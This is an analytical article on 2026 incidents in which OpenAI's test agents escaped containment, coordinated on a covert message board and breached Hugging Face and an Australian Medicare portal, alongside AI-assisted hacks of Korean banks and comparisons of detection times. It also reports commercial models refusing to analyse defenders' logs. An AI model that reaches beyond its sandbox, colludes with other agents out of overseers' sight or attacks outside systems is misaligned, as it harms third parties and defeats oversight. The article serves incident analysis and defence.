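In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost five weeks of full-time work to read all the messages.

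Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A security team that plans by asking who would want to attack it would have had little reason to consider OpenAI a threat.

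The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's working systems early on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they began running commands on one machine, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Dubach added up the daily totals in the company's report and got 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July, or about 3,500 a day.

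For comparison, each team in April's Locked Shields exercise faced an average of 250 attacks a day. An attack can consist of many actions, so the two counts aren't equivalent. But each team had about 250 people who knew when the attacks would start, while Hugging Face had to rely on the staff who were available on a summer weekend.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The table follows OpenAI's report, and shows that people at the company had noticed parts of the problem since May.

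| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and going online |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | Monitoring software raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the software service they have been using for messages | Responders find that agents have taken control of it, and rebuild it |
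| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests, and agents get online again the next day | Nobody at OpenAI raises an alarm |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | Monitoring software raises an alert, and responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
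| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI identifies its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings, and the entry for 27 June supports that. The software raised an alert two weeks before the attack. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared service as a message board, but let the run continue. The alert may have looked harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking, much as the radar contact at Pearl Harbor was dismissed because American bombers were expected.

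The information also didn't reach enough people. When responders rebuilt the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. They fixed the flaws they could see and restarted the tests.

OpenAI's new rules address both problems. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring software flags worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test. An hour is also much shorter than the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face. But the rule will be hard to keep if false alarms interrupt researchers every day.

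OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for, and the next group of agents may behave differently. An alert alone wouldn't have been enough, since there was one in June.

Most of what we know about the warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had six days on its premises, and the company's response was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Because they had so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, OpenAI reported the decision of 27 June despite having good reason to leave it out,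 so its account of that day is probably accurate.

### Identifying the attacker

On 16 July, three days after cutting off the agents, Hugging Face still didn't know whose they were or which model they used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys.

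OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had seen one of OpenAI's internal addresses in its own investigation. The two companies therefore identified the source by sharing their findings, about a day after OpenAI's alert and a week after the attack ended. This might have taken much longer if the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

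Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted much faster attribution, and this case shows why a government might want it too. A company can manage a week without knowing who attacked it if it can repair its machines in the meantime. The same delay would be more dangerous if the target were a military network and another country looked like the obvious suspect. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the incident also raised questions about liability and disclosure standards, which technical investigation would not settle.

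### What the two companies had prepared

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The company already had a system in which language models sorted security alerts, and that system spotted the intrusion. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days.

The analysis nearly stalled at the start because commercial AI models refused to process the records, which contained real attack material. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and now advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before an incident. A live exercise with realistic logs would have exposed this problem in minutes, but a tabletop exercise would probably have missed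 it, because a participant could say "we'll analyse the logs with AI" without anyone having to try it.

The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. It doesn't say how long an alert took to reach someone during the weekend of the attack.

OpenAI's thresholds gave less protection, because they required safeguards during development only for a Critical model. The agents escaped from an internal test, mostly using a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. On 6 August, 26 days after the attack began, OpenAI first concluded that a model might be Critical. Developers have to run hacking tests to find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so they need a test environment that can contain a model above that threshold.

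### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the agent bypassed blocks and opened files that weren't public. Albanese said the government didn't believe the agent had reached personal information, but that three other systems might be affected.

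OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The government complained about the delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks*.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the intrusion, depending on which day in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. These delays need different remedies, because no reporting deadline would have shortened the first one. As for the second, even a ten-day wait would exceed New York's coming 72-hour limit on reporting incidents, and the actual wait may have exceeded California's 15-day limit. But those laws concern reports to state authorities, and they might not cover an intrusion with no known injury or financial loss.

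Like the officials in RAND's European exercises, the Australian government depended on a developer for information. In this case the developer was also the source of the intrusion, which gives a government an even stronger reason to monitor its own systems. The Hugging Face agents chose their target because they thought it held something useful for a test, so agents may have reasons to target even health statistics.

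### The South Korean banks

On 28 September, someone attacked Shinhan Bank through a service for loan brokers and exposed the data of about 25,000 customers. Other firms soon found breaches too. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (The Korea Times, 2026) counted seven affected firms on 5 October. The number rose to 16 by 14 October and 37 by 5 November, when *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported 40 incidents in total and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen.

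The number of affected firms doubled in about eight days and then again in about 18. These doubling times reflect how quickly firms found and reported breaches, which may be very different from how quickly attackers made them. Early reports were also unreliable. KB Kookmin Bank first said that 119 customers were affected and later raised the number to 2,210. In October, the Financial Services Commission, the national regulator, said that the exposed information included names and national identification numbers, but in November it said that the leaked data included neither.

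#### What is known about AI's part

The best evidence of AI use comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which found files that an attacker left open on the internet. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* says the files included records of sessions with an AI programming tool and settings for ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI models to test networks for weaknesses. The attacker had also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. This is good evidence that at least one person used AI in a campaign against Korean financial firms.

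The evidence doesn't establish that AI carried out all 40 incidents, or how much of the work a person did. The regulator's chairman said in early October that he couldn't rule out AI. A government official later told AFP that use of ARTEX was "highly likely", according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, but the authorities hadn't established that AI had carried out the attacks. Lim Jong-in of Korea University argues in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that people would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Speed is weaker evidence of AI use than the attacker's own files, because hackers have long used ordinary software to try many targets quickly.

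Nobody has confirmed who hacked the South Korean banks. *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) notes that personal details in the files are inconsistent, and that police haven't decided whether they are looking for one person or a group. Investigators also detected North Korean internet addresses in later breaches, but attackers can route traffic through other countries.

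#### Warnings, self-checks and budgets

After a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025, regulators repeatedly told financial firms to improve their security. Yet The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) reports that an emergency check of 555 firms found deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing security updates and no monitoring at night. Attackers can exploit these familiar weaknesses without AI, though AI probably makes it easier to find every firm that has them.

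The emergency check may have missed more. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* says that most firms had rated their own defences adequate, and that Daishin Securities and two other companies reported breaches two weeks after the results came out. Daishin had noticed suspicious access on 17 October and blocked it at once, but it needed ten days and outside help to search more than 60,000 signals and confirm that data on 38,490 customers had leaked.

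That work is a better guide to the burden on defenders than the number of incidents. South Korea's internet security agency normally receives about seven breach reports a day, and 40 more over five weeks would add about one a day. But one team spending ten days on each of 37 firms would need more than a year. Police assigned 28 investigators to the case, fewer than one for each firm.

Money alone hadn't been enough. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent nearly 124 billion won on information security the year before. The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026) reports that Shinhan plans to almost triple its budget, but that KB Kookmin expected to spend only 60 per cent of its 2026 budget. KB Kookmin had 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 IT staff, and its chief information security officer also held four other positions.

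Some of the earlier spending may have helped. The attackers targeted outer systems, such as those for brokers and employees, and didn't reach the banks' core systems. The regulator said customers' money was safe, although some smaller firms lost their own funds. The banks seem to have protected their core systems better than the outer ones, which held the personal data.

### How the delays compare

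All the times in the table start from the first known access.

| Case | Detection | Identifying who was responsible | Telling those affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | About 2 days at most | 9 days | 5 days, by public notice | Access cut after about 2 days |
| Hugging Face, seen from OpenAI | 8 days | 9 days | 9 days | Tests stopped from day 8, and all training and use of the main model by day 14 |
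| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days, by OpenAI | 44 to 74 days, by OpenAI | 84 days | Investigation under way by late September |
| South Korean banks | 15 to 68 hours at three banks | Not confirmed | 3 days at Shinhan, by public notice | Sector-wide review ordered 4 days after the Shinhan attack |

*From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, gives detection times of 15 hours 26 minutes for Shinhan, 41 hours 44 minutes for Hana and 67 hours 41 minutes for KB Kookmin. These times would be good for detecting professional testers in a 12-week regulatory test, but too slow to prevent something like the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's agents spread through the company's systems less than 13 hours after their first command there.

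An agency could meet CISA's three-day repair deadline and still lose control of its network on the first night. CISA's advice to assess the most urgent flaws within two hours is much closer to the speed of the July attack.

Developers reacted more slowly than the institutions they affected. Hugging Face detected the attack about six days before OpenAI raised its own alarm, and Australia waited 12 weeks to be notified. A public body that expects prompt warning from a developer should plan for the possibility that the developer doesn't know about the incident. With only a handful of incidents, though, a few unusual ones could easily misrepresent the typical delay.

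### Containment and pauses

The most effective responses were fairly ordinary. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials before it knew who had them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review* reports that KB Kookmin shut down the affected server on the day it noticed signs of a leak. South Korea's financial supervisor sent about 500 firms the internet addresses attackers had used, so they could look for the same intruders.

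OpenAI could go further because it controlled the attacker. It blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, reported shutting down the research model and its relatives by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model two days later. On 29 July it found and shut down another version it had missed. Evidently, a company needs a complete list of a model's copies before an emergency in which it may have to shut the model down.

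OpenAI's wider training pauses began in August, too late to help Hugging Face. But they kept the company from training more capable agents while it was still repairing the environment that earlier ones had escaped from, and gave it time to extend its monitoring to training and tests. OpenAI had to pause again in September, so the August pause hadn't fixed everything.

A pause also wouldn't have stopped the attacker in South Korea. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also used commercial AI services. Those companies could close his accounts, but he could have continued without them.

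Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. OpenAI is therefore also changing how it trains and instructs its models. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. The reduction is large, but OpenAI runs a great many agents. If 700 would have joined an attack before, up to seven might still do so. Even one could matter, since a single agent set up the message board that the others used.

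### Attacks that left less evidence

The public learns about breaches far more often than about attacks that failed. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected hacking attempts in the same wave, and neither confirmed a leak. They may have had better defences, or the attacker may have switched to easier targets. We don't know which, so we can't credit their preparation, but leaving them out would make the sector look worse prepared than it was.

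Reports of many successful attacks also give too little detail. IBM found that AI played a part in one in four malicious breaches at 602 organisations in the year to February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. That part could be anything from writing an email to carrying out an attack autonomously. Tom's Hardware mentions a security company's claim that hackers linked to China had carried out fully autonomous attacks on Taiwan, but this is hard to check without the evidence behind it.

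Investigators could still learn more about the Hugging Face case. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. Interviews would let them ask why the alert of 27 June didn't stop the test, a question the first investigation had no mandate to pursue.

South Korea's regulator could also test whether its emergency check was useful. If the check's results were unrelated to risk, about 23 per cent of the 37 breached firms, or eight or nine, should be among the 130 with known deficiencies. A much higher number would suggest that the check identified the vulnerable firms, provided that the regulator counted only breaches that began after the check. A number close to nine would suggest that a firm's "adequate" rating of its own defences is a poor guide to whether someone can break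 in.
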